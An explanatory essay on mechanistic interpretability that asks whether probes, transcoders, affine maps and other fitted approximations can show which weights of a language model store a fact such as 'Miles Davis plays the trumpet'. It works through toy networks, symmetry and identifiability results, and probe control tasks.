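# Can fitted approximations of a language model show where its knowledge is stored?

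## What a fitted approximation is and what it could tell us about the weights

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Given the words "Miles Davis plays the", a capable model ranks "trumpet" first. The words don't mention a trumpet, so the information must come from the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks produce their outputs, want to know where in the model that information is stored. The model's numbers, called weights, are numerous and hard to interpret, so researchers often fit a simpler approximation to a part of the model and study that instead. How much the approximation can reveal about the weights depends on how a transformer processes the sentence.

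### From "Miles Davis" to "trumpet"

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of positions, one for each token (a word or a piece of one), so this prompt takes up about four. The model first looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still favour because it is small, each row has 768 numbers. That row is the starting value of the position's *residual stream*, a running total. In each layer, attention heads and MLPs take the current vector as input, compute something from it and add the result back in. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and twelve MLPs. They all add to the same stream, so earlier components can affect later ones, and *MechRL* (2026) counts roughly 32,000 such connections.

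Attention heads move information between positions. At "Davis", a head scores how relevant each earlier position is and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. The vector at "Davis" then also reflects "Miles", so it fits Miles Davis better than Bette Davis or Jefferson Davis.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Leaving out some constant terms, it computes

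MLP(x) = B · σ(A · x)

where x is the incoming vector, A and B are matrices, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. In GPT-2 small, A turns 768 numbers into 3,072 and B turns those back into 768. A common reading treats this as a lookup table. Each row of A responds to some pattern in x, and the matching column of B is what the layer adds when the pattern is present. If the pattern is "Miles Davis", the added vector might carry "trumpet", and perhaps also his birthplace.

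The trumpet example comes from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023), which also sketches an account that earlier work suggests. In this account, MLPs in the first half of the model add facts about the man to the vector at "Davis". Later, attention heads at the final position ("the") pick out the fact needed to complete the prompt. The model then multiplies the last vector at that position by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and "trumpet" scores highest. This account is a hypothesis about which components do what, and nobody can check it by looking at A and B.

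### Two meanings of "in the model"

Training sets the model's *weights*, also called parameters, which are the numbers in the embedding matrix, the matrices inside the attention heads, and A and B. The weights are the same for every prompt and determine what the model computes on each one. *Activations* are the vectors the model computes while it processes one input, such as the residual stream at "Davis", and they don't persist after the run ends.

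"The fact is in the model" can therefore mean that some activation carries "trumpet" during this run, or that some weights hold it whether or not anyone is running the model. The first can be true without the second. In the prompt "Miles Davis, the famous trumpeter, plays the", an activation late in the sentence may well carry "trumpet", but the model could have copied it from the text, and the activation alone wouldn't show whether it had.

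The original prompt does not contain the answer, so, as Hernandez and colleagues point out, the information must be somewhere in the weights. This leaves open which weights hold it. It could be in a few columns of one B matrix, spread over all twelve layers in thousands of small contributions, or arranged in a way that gives it no useful location.

### The objects that researchers fit

A *fitted approximation* is any function that researchers estimate in order to imitate or read part of a model. It is separate from the model and has its own parameters.

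The simplest fitted approximation is the *probe*, a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property from an activation. A probe might take the vector at "Davis" and return the probability that the person plays the trumpet. To answer a yes-or-no question from a GPT-2 small vector, a linear probe needs one number for each entry of the vector, plus a constant.

An *affine map* outputs a whole vector, Ws + b, where s is the activation at the subject, W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. This output approximates the activation that the model itself would produce near the end of its computation, and the model's output matrix can turn it into a word. The map is called a *linear relational embedding*, or LRE, when researchers estimate W and b for one relation, such as "plays the instrument", from the model's Jacobians (matrices of derivatives, which give the effect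 of a small change in one activation on a later one).

*Sparse autoencoders* also work on activations, but researchers don't have to choose the property in advance. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an internal code. A sparse autoencoder is penalised during training for codes in which many units are active at once, so it has to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). Training does not require features to make sense to a reader. A person or another model labels them afterwards by looking at the texts on which each one is most active.

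A *transcoder* has much the same form as a sparse autoencoder. In the notation of *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), it takes a vector of d numbers, computes a sparse code of n numbers and returns d numbers. But a transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it models a step of the computation, while a sparse autoencoder models the contents of one vector. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, describes the move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders as a more radical change than researchers appreciated at the time. A model of a computation can get the computation wrong, whereas a set of features that reconstructs a vector is at worst an awkward way to describe it.

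*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Substituting these reconstructions for the real MLPs while keeping the attention layers produces a *replacement model*, which runs from prompt to output like the original.

The last type is the *verbalizer*, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. Šekrst and Geld discuss a version called the natural language autoencoder, in which researchers adapt two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation where a word's embedding would normally go and writes a short description. The other, cut off after the layer that the activation came from, turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards both copies when that vector is close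 to the original. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can pass this test by identifying the activation without explaining it. Suppose the description is "This state occurs on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news." If the second copy needs only the first half to find the right vector, the other half could be false without lowering the reward.

The table gives rough sizes for GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights. The sizes that depend on the number of features are based on 24,576 features per layer, or 32 for each entry of the activation.

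| Fitted object | Takes in | Gives out | Parameters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, yes or no | one activation | a probability | 769 |
| Affine map, one relation | activation at the subject | a late activation | 0.59 million |
| Sparse autoencoder | one activation | the same activation, rebuilt | 38 million |
| Transcoder | input of one MLP | output of that MLP | 38 million |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the stream at every layer | outputs of all MLPs | 1.7 billion |
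| Verbalizer | one activation | a description in words | 124 million, plus the second copy |

One MLP in GPT-2 small has 4.7 million weights, so the transcoder that imitates it is eight times as large, and the cross-layer transcoder is almost fourteen times the size of the entire model. These approximations are "simpler" only in that few of their parts are active at a time, and they have enough parameters to learn things from their training data that the model never learned.

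### What one might claim on the strength of a fit

Suppose the fit is good. At least three different claims might follow, and they need different evidence.

A *readout claim* is that someone with access to the activations can recover the information. A probe supports this claim if it predicts the right instrument for musicians outside its training data, and the same probe does clearly worse where there is nothing to find. A *function claim* is the stronger claim that the approximation predicts what the model will do, even after an intervention. To test it, researchers could use the affine map to calculate a change to the vector at "Davis" that should make the answer "guitar", then make that change in the real model and check whether it outputs "guitar". A *storage claim* is that these particular weights hold the fact. Evidence for it has to involve the weights themselves. At a minimum, changing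 those weights should change the model's answer about the fact, however the question is phrased, and leave its answers about unrelated facts the same.

The word "faithful" has several meanings that are easy to confuse. Hernandez and colleagues call an LRE faithful to the extent that its top-scoring word matches the model's. A plainer name for this is *prediction agreement*, and establishing it only requires running both on new subjects and counting the matches. *MechRL* applies the word to a circuit, a subset of the model's real components, whose predictions barely change when the rest of the model is patched away.

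*Mechanistic faithfulness* further requires the approximation to reach its output by the same steps as the model. Olah compares the problem to sorting algorithms. Many procedures put a list in the same order, so the sorted list does not show which one ran. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this property "explanatory faithfulness" and defines it as how closely an explanation's intermediate activations match the model's at each layer, over some set of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues test for mechanistic faithfulness by making the same perturbation in the approximation and the model and comparing the downstream effects.

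Olah also gives a reason for some optimism about transcoders. Each one has to match the real model after a single layer, which leaves far less room for a different method than matching only the final answer would. (Two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same program.) Even so, Ayonrinde and Jaburi place their kind of faithfulness at the level of the algorithm, one level above the matrix multiplications that carry it out. A mechanistically faithful account would narrow the search for a fact by showing at which layer "trumpet" first appears. It would not by itself identify the weights, in that layer or earlier ones, that put it there.

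### The worry

Stated exactly, the worry is that researchers establish something about the object they added and then assert it of the weights.

Suppose an affine map with matrix W and vector b predicts the right instrument for nearly every musician. The map then captures the relation "plays the instrument", but W is not among the model's weights, so this doesn't show that the model stores the relation as a matrix. Researchers computed W to approximate the joint effect of many layers of attention and MLPs. Even if the map is perfect, W does not contain the fact about Miles Davis, because the same W is used for Cat Stevens and his guitar. The information specific to Davis comes from the input s, and earlier layers have already added it there.

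The terms used in transcoder research make it easy to confuse the transcoder's weights with the language model's. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) presents a "weights-based" analysis of circuits through MLP layers, but the weights that represent each MLP in that analysis are the transcoder's. Ameisen and colleagues also study "global weights", and they state plainly that these belong to the replacement model, though a summary can easily omit that qualifier.

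Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that because the fitted functions are built differently from the network, it is hard to relate an explanation based on them to the parameters and nonlinearities that do the computing. They add that such an explanation gives little guidance to anyone who wants to make a precise change to the model by editing its weights.

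Rudin (2018) made this argument before transcoders existed, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The example was COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a linear model can depend on race even if COMPAS doesn't use it. The linear model may have been a fair summary of the scores, but it could not show which inputs COMPAS used. Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of "explanations".

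### Why an approximation can still be informative

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies to Rudin and others that this worry, taken too far, would rule out most of science. Fleisher reconstructs their argument as saying that the explaining model computes a different function from the original, that it sometimes gives different answers, and that a model with both defects probably provides no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two claims and rejects the third. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, for example, treats a gas as molecules that never interact. Real molecules do interact, and the law's predictions go wrong at high pressure. Physicists have the more accurate van der Waals equation, but a student who learns the ideal gas law still learns something true about how pressure depends on volume and temperature.

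Some useful falsehoods lead to wrong conclusions, though. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the institute limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to five kilometres but let nitrogen from farms travel much further, so the model attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms. Sullivan applies the view that an idealization may distort only what makes no difference to the thing it is meant to explain. The gas law can leave out molecular interactions because they barely affect the pressure of a thin, warm gas, but the distance road nitrogen travels greatly affects how much of the pollution comes from each source.

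Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes two ways of using an inexact description. When a body falls from rest through thin air, v = gt gives its early speed almost exactly. Norton calls this an approximation, an inexact statement about the real body. The same equation holds perfectly for an imagined body falling in a vacuum. That second system is an idealization, and the real body may not share all its properties. The distinction applies closely to fitted approximations of a language model. "The model's answer changes roughly linearly with s" is an approximation that describes the model itself, whereas "the relation is the matrix W" describes a second system.

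So the defence of approximations is a good one, but whether it applies depends on the question. An approximation can still predict what the model will answer, or how the answer will change when someone alters an activation, even if it misrepresents how the work is divided among the weights. But to show which weights hold "trumpet", it has to represent that division correctly.

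## Theory: the same facts can be stored in different weights

An approximation can show which weights hold "trumpet" only if it would have been different had the model stored the fact elsewhere. Often it would have been the same, and we can see why in a network small enough to work through by hand.

### Two networks with the same answers

Take four musicians in a fixed order: Miles Davis, Louis Armstrong, Cat Stevens and Jimi Hendrix. The input is a *one-hot* vector, with a 1 in the musician's place and 0 everywhere else, so Hendrix is (0, 0, 0, 1). The output gives a score to each of four instruments. A matrix F contains the facts, with one column per musician:

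| | Davis | Armstrong | Stevens | Hendrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trumpet | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| guitar | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| piano | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| drums | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying F by Hendrix's vector picks out the last column, (0, 1, 0, 0), which means "guitar".

A network with two layers and no nonlinear function can also do this job. Its output is W₂ · W₁ · x. In network A, the first layer is the identity matrix I, which leaves its input unchanged, and the second layer is F. Network B has the same two layers in reverse order. For Hendrix, the vector between the layers is still (0, 0, 0, 1) in network A but already (0, 1, 0, 0) in network B. Both networks output "guitar".

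Networks A and B agree on every other input too, because F · I and I · F both equal F. The Jacobian from input to output is also F in both. An affine map from subject to answer, of the kind that Hernandez and colleagues estimate, would therefore have W = F and b = 0 for both networks. It would make no errors, and it would correctly predict the effect of any change to the input. But F is the second layer's weight matrix in network A and the first layer's in network B, and no approximation of the network as a whole can show which layer contains F.

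The facts can also be split between the layers. Another network could merge Davis and Armstrong into one middle unit and keep Stevens and Hendrix separate until the second layer. The trumpet facts would then be in the first layer and the guitar facts in the second.

### A probe on the middle vector

Suppose researchers fit a linear probe to the middle vector, where a positive score means trumpet and a negative score means guitar. They start the probe's weights at zero, train it on Davis (+1) and Stevens (−1), and keep Armstrong and Hendrix for testing.

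In network A, training sets the weights to (1, 0, −1, 0). Armstrong's 1 is in the second place, where the weight is still zero, so his score is zero, which favours neither instrument. The same happens with Hendrix. If the researchers train the probe on all four musicians instead, the weights become (1, 1, −1, −1), which is the trumpet row of F minus the guitar row, and the probe makes no mistakes. But the probe learned the facts from the researchers' labels. It would have fitted any of the sixteen ways of labelling four musicians equally well, which is why researchers also train control probes on arbitrary labels.

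In network B, the middle vector for Davis is (1, 0, 0, 0) and for Stevens (0, 1, 0, 0), so training the probe on those two gives it weights of (1, −1, 0, 0). Armstrong has the same middle vector as Davis and scores +1, while Hendrix scores −1. Both scores are correct, although the probe was not trained on either musician. The one-hot input contains no information about instruments, so that information must come from the first layer.

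The probe's success on new subjects is thus fairly strong evidence that the facts enter before the point where the probe is attached. Failure is weaker evidence that they enter later, because a more complicated network might have computed the instrument by that point in a form that a linear probe can't use.

Changing the weights can mislead as well. Suppose someone changed the last column of network A's first layer to (1, 0, 0, 0). The second layer would then receive the same input for Hendrix as for Davis, so the answer for Hendrix would change to "trumpet" while the other three answers stayed the same. The first layer of network A holds nothing about instruments, but this result could suggest that it stores the fact. If the network also stored birthplaces, the edit would make it give Davis's birthplace for Hendrix, which would reveal the mistake.

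### Symmetries of the weights

Networks A and B are two of very many networks that solve the same task. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with Q · W₁ and W₂ with W₂ · Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because the two changes cancel in the product. Q might rotate or stretch the middle vector. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives a formula for every pair of matrices that solves a given task in a two-layer linear network. These solutions include more than Q can produce from any one network. For instance, no invertible Q turns network A into network B, because the first layer of A keeps all four musicians distinct and the first layer of B keeps only two groups. The task doesn't require the middle vector to distinguish between the trumpeters Davis and Armstrong, so it may or may not do so.

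Nonlinear functions remove some of this freedom, but some changes to the weights still leave the network's output the same. One can swap two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. If the nonlinear function is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, one can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. One can add a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, or duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies.

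Some of these symmetries are a bigger problem than others for claims about where a fact is stored. Reordering is harmless, because the fact moves with its neuron. Rescaling leaves the fact in place but makes the size of a weight a poor guide to its importance. Rotation is worse, because it can spread a fact stored in one neuron across all of them.

Braun and colleagues also let the weights of a linear network drift at random among solutions with identical outputs. A linear probe trained on the starting representation soon stopped working. In another experiment, they altered the weights of a ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits until a plot of the hidden activations for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same.

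### What identical predictions do settle

A property is *identifiable* from behaviour if all models with the same behaviour share it. The layer that holds F is not identifiable. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) ask whether the linear properties that researchers keep finding in language models are identifiable.

Marconato and colleagues describe a language model by two functions. One turns a text x into a vector f(x), the last activation before the output. The other gives each token y a vector g(y), which is its row in the output matrix. The probability of y after x is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), so predictions depend only on these dot products. Multiplying every f(x) by an invertible matrix and adjusting g to compensate leaves the predictions unchanged. They prove that if two models give the same probabilities to every next token after every text, then their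 vectors differ only by an invertible linear map, except in directions that have no effect on any prediction.

Suppose f(x) has three entries, but the differences between token vectors all lie in a plane. The part of f(x) perpendicular to that plane could then take any value without changing the model's predictions. The *diversity condition* rules this out by requiring that the text vectors and the differences between token vectors each span the whole space.

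The property that matters most here is *relational linearity*. Let s be a text such as "Miles Davis" and q a query such as "plays the". The query is linear if there are a matrix A and a vector a such that, for every s,

f(s followed by q) = A · f(s) + a

at least in the directions that distinguish the possible answers. Marconato and colleagues prove that this holds either in all models with a given next-token distribution or in none, provided that the directions involved are ones that affect predictions. The reason is easiest to see when the diversity condition holds and both models use vectors of the same length. If the second model's vectors are f′, with f = M · f′, then substituting into the equation gives

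f′(s followed by q) = M⁻¹ · A · M · f′(s) + M⁻¹ · a

which is again an affine map, written in different coordinates.

The theorem holds whatever weights compute f, which covers the whole computation from the text to the last vector. If one model kept its instrument facts in early MLPs and another kept them in late attention heads, but their predictions were identical, relational linearity would hold in both or in neither. Finding it would therefore not be evidence for one location over the other.

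The theorem has two limits. It doesn't cover layers in the middle of the model, where Hernandez and colleagues take their subject vector. Two models with the same predictions could therefore differ in whether the step from layer 10 to the end is close to linear, and that difference might be evidence of where the computation happens. The theorem also requires the two distributions to be exactly equal. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that real models may lack the capacity to match the distribution of their training text. Even with enough capacity, they couldn't match it exactly, because the formula gives every sequence some probability and some sequences never occur.

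### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

Interventions test the steps inside a network as well as its answers. In *causal abstraction*, researchers propose an algorithm with some intermediate variable and look for the part of the network's activations that plays the same role. They then copy that part from one input's run into another's and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. To find that part, they train an *alignment map*, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. In most studies this map is linear.

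Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction of this kind the method is empty. Given a flexible enough alignment map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- Every layer gives different activations to different inputs, so that no layer loses information.
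- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to line up with the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that newly initialised transformers almost surely satisfy the assumption about different activations, if one ignores rounding. The assumption about reachable outputs can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

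The activation still identifies the input, so a flexible map can compute what the algorithm would do and write in an activation that leads to the required output. The network only has to pass the result along. As with the probe on network A, the facts come from the training signal rather than the network, but here the fitted map passes a test by intervention.

In the experiments, the alignment worked even on networks that can't do the task, which goes further than the theorem. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of small language models, and sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If the text introduces Juana and Kristi, and Kristi then gives away a mango, the model should name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly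 with Pythia models whose weights were still random. The version with 410 million parameters began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. A network with random weights has not learned any algorithm, so its high score must come from the map.

The remedy, which also exposed the probe on network A, is to test the map on data that leaves out whatever it could have memorised. The alignment failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training sentences. But the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, and Sutter and colleagues say that their proof doesn't explain this. An ordinary held-out test set may therefore be too easy.

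*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under all corresponding interventions without this agreement determining where in the network each variable is. To locate the variables, researchers also need to assign separate blocks of the network to separate variables.

### Facts in the MLP, in attention or in the embeddings

Work on small transformers suggests that real transformers are no less flexible in where they can store facts than the networks in the two-network example, which have no attention and no nonlinear function.

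Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, study a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP. Each input hides a subject token and a relation token among irrelevant ones, and the model must produce the matching answer. The embeddings are random and fixed, so they contain no facts. Storage works through an *associative memory*, which in the simplest case is a matrix built by adding up one term for each fact:

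W = (trumpet vector) · (Davis vector)ᵀ + (guitar vector) · (Stevens vector)ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by the Davis vector returns the trumpet vector, because the Davis vector's dot product with itself is 1. The other terms add a little noise, since random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. The right answer gets the top score as long as the number of facts in the matrix stays below a limit roughly proportional to the number of entries in W.

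Nichani and colleagues prove that the attention layer can store all the facts in this way without an MLP. They also prove that the MLP can store them, as a key-value store, while attention finds the subject and the relation. Both versions answer every question correctly. When they trained models on 1,024 facts, accuracy stayed near 100% as they exchanged MLP parameters for attention parameters, as long as attention stayed large enough to pick out the two relevant tokens. So two transformers that give the same answers may store the facts in different places, one in its MLPs and the other in its attention layer.

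*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) adds a third location, the embeddings, by letting the model learn them. The first layer of network B is already in effect an embedding table, because multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector picks out a column. Each musician's entry in that table is the answer.

Their setting has N subjects and R relations, and each relation pairs the subjects at random with N possible answers. Theorem 4.1 states that a one-layer transformer can recall all N × R facts with embeddings of 6R log₂N + 1 numbers. With 4,096 subjects and 8 relations, that is 577 numbers per embedding for 32,768 facts.

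1. Every possible answer gets a code, a list of 6 log₂N entries that are each +1 or −1. With 4,096 answers, a code has 72 entries.
2. A subject's embedding is a stack of R codes, one for its answer under each relation, followed by a zero. The embedding of relation number j is all zeros except for a final entry of j.
3. Attention adds the two embeddings together. The result contains all of the subject's answers and the number of the relation in question.
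4. For each block k of the stack, the MLP computes a penalty p = 2|k − j|, which is 0 for the block in question and at least 2 for any other. It then replaces every entry v by ReLU(v − p) − ReLU(−v − p). With p = 0 this gives back v. With p of 2 or more, both terms are zero, because v is only ever +1 or −1.
5. Adding up the blocks leaves the code of the right answer.

The MLP in this construction would be the same for any set of facts, because it only selects. The facts still take up space in the embedding table, and Ravfogel and colleagues note that the total number of parameters is similar to that of earlier constructions. They also show that, if each answer belongs to just one subject and one relation, the facts can instead be stored in the answers' embeddings, where each answer's vector is the subject's code followed by the relation's code. Attention can then produce the right vector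 by addition, without the MLP.

### Freezing the MLP and swapping the facts

A construction shows what is possible, but training might find something else. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, along with control models whose subject embeddings were frozen at their random starting values. Models with learned embeddings could memorise up to 16 relations once each embedding had 128 numbers, while those with frozen embeddings needed 512 numbers per embedding to memorise 16.

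They then fitted a linear map for each relation, from a subject's embedding to the vector of its answer, and tested it on subjects not used in the fitting. The map was almost always right for learned embeddings and at chance for frozen ones, which matches the results for networks B and A, respectively, on a larger scale. These results are also more informative than most probe results, because an embedding is both an activation and a row of the model's weights, so whatever a probe can recover from it for new subjects is in that row.

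This still left open what the MLP was doing, so Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether they could change the model's facts by changing only the subject embeddings. After training, they froze the rest of the model and drew a new set of random facts. They used the fitted linear maps in reverse to calculate, for each subject, the embedding from which those maps would give the new answers. They then put these embeddings into the model and, without further training, tested it on the new facts. If the MLP had been a key-value store for the old facts, accuracy should have been at chance. They report that it was substantial. In the control models, the same procedure gave accuracy near chance.

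This is about as strong as evidence for a storage claim gets. The researchers replaced one set of weights, and the model's answers changed to match, on facts that no other weights could have held. The test needed a fitted approximation but was run on the real model. The evidence is weaker for the old facts, because wherever accuracy on the new facts fell short of 100%, either the linear maps were inexact or the MLP had been storing something after all.

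The models' mistakes also differed. Ravfogel and colleagues trained some models that were too small to hold all the facts and compared two that got a little over half of them right. With learned embeddings, 84% of the errors were the right subject's answer to a different relation, compared with 39% with frozen embeddings. One would expect this kind of error if the MLP had selected the wrong block. When models behave differently, their behaviour can therefore give some indication of how they store facts.

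Applying this to a full-size language model is harder because "Miles Davis" is more than one token, so no single row of the embedding table can hold the facts about him. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the stacked structure might instead form in intermediate layers, and their probes of pretrained models are consistent with this. But an intermediate activation is computed from weights rather than stored as a row of them, so finding the structure there would not show which weights produced it.

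### Narrowing the choice

The proofs in this section describe what can happen when nothing restricts the network or the approximation. In practice, researchers can restrict the approximation, and training restricts the network.

Keeping the alignment map linear is one such restriction. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, roughly tracking the model's own accuracy. In a small network that judges whether two pairs of items are alike, linear maps did clearly worse at the third layer, while nonlinear maps hid this difference by doing well at every layer. But linearity is an assumption about how networks encode information, so requiring it can make the answer unique without making it correct. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more believable but admit that they can't give a formal reason,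 and their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself.

Another restriction is to fit each layer separately. Doing this to the two small networks would give I then F for network A and F then I for network B, which would remove the ambiguity. This is why Olah is optimistic about transcoders.

Marconato and colleagues observe that language models are more regular than their theorem requires. Simple plots of the vectors show parallel lines, which could be badly distorted without changing the models' predictions. Something else, perhaps the architecture or the training algorithm, must make training more likely to produce regular solutions.

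Braun and colleagues show how a preference for small weights would do this in linear networks. Their formula gives a minimum of about 5.66 for the sum of the squared weights in this task. That sum is 8 in both network A and network B. Network B reaches the minimum if we drop its two unused middle units and multiply its first layer by 0.84 and its second by 1.19. Rescaling can't bring network A to the minimum, because Davis and Armstrong have the same middle vector in every minimal solution. The second layer then receives the same input for both, so the facts about who plays what must be in the first layer.

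Even this preference doesn't determine which neurons hold the facts. Rotating the middle vector and undoing the rotation in the second layer changes neither the answers nor the sum of squares. In a transformer's MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which rules out most such rotations, but nothing similar rules out rotations of the residual stream between the layers.

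## Trained probes and the controls that test them

The probe on network A labelled four musicians correctly only because it had learned the answers from the researchers' labels, and the network was small enough for us to see this in its weights. Nobody can check a real language model that way, so researchers rely on controls, which measure how well the same probe does when the model can't be supplying the answer. They developed most of these controls after a boom in probing between 2016 and 2019. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the boom produced a large catalogue of properties that researchers could read from activations.

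### How to train and score a probe

Suppose we want to know which of ten instruments a musician plays. We have the activation h at the last token of the musician's name, and h has 4,096 entries, a common size in models with around eight billion weights. A linear probe has a weight vector w and a constant b for each instrument, and the probability it gives to instrument k is

p(k) = exp(w_k · h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h + b_j)

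where the sum runs over all ten instruments. With only two classes this reduces to the logistic formula:

p(trumpet) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The probe has 40,970 numbers, with 40,960 in the ten weight vectors and ten constants. To train it, researchers run the language model on many names, save h for each and pair it with the correct instrument. They then adjust the probe's numbers to make the correct instruments more probable, without changing the language model's weights. They usually score the probe by its accuracy on names held out of training.

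The probe must be tested on names it was not trained on. Unless the vectors line up in some special way, a linear probe on 4,096 entries can fit any labels for up to 4,097 examples, so a perfect score on a few thousand training musicians would mean nothing.

Current studies often train probes with far fewer examples than parameters. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes to tell sentences about moral content, such as loyalty and betrayal, from matched neutral ones. Each probe had 2,049 parameters and 64 training sentences. Because the study compares the directions of the probes' weight vectors, Reblitz-Richardson tested whether those directions were stable by retraining each probe on 200 resampled versions of its training set and measuring how far the direction moved. The directions for six kinds of moral content had an average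 cosine similarity of 0.26, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. To check whether this overlap was a side effect of the method, Reblitz-Richardson built directions for non-moral concepts in the same way. Their average similarity was 0.013, which suggests that the method alone did not produce the overlap.

### Control tasks

Even a held-out test can be too easy. In part-of-speech tagging, most words in the test sentences also appear in the training sentences. A probe can therefore do well by memorising each word's most common tag, such as "verb" for "walk", whether or not the language model encodes anything about grammar.

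In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how accurate a probe can be by memorising a tag for each word. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 parts of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. The language model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They call predicting these random tags a *control task*, and define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

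They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. These are the results for its first layer above the word embeddings, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

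The large hidden layer improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it made little difference.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identities are easier to read there.

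*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the use of selectivity to judge probes. It tested a probe that tunes a prompt instead of training a classifier. The probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random tags are unrelated to the activations. Activations carry the identity of the word, which is part of what a probe needs to predict the word's random tag.

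Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original design to part-of-speech tagging, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The 2026 probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when researchers patch them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

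Facts about people need a slightly different test. The instrument someone plays, like a random tag, cannot be worked out from their name, so the result to look for is again success on musicians outside the probe's training data. But names do contain some hints, so a probe for nationality could predict "Japanese" from an unfamiliar surname, and a control task with random labels would not detect this.

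### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights can serve as a control for a trained probe. The network has learned no facts, so whatever the probe recovers from its activations must come from the input or from the probe's own training.

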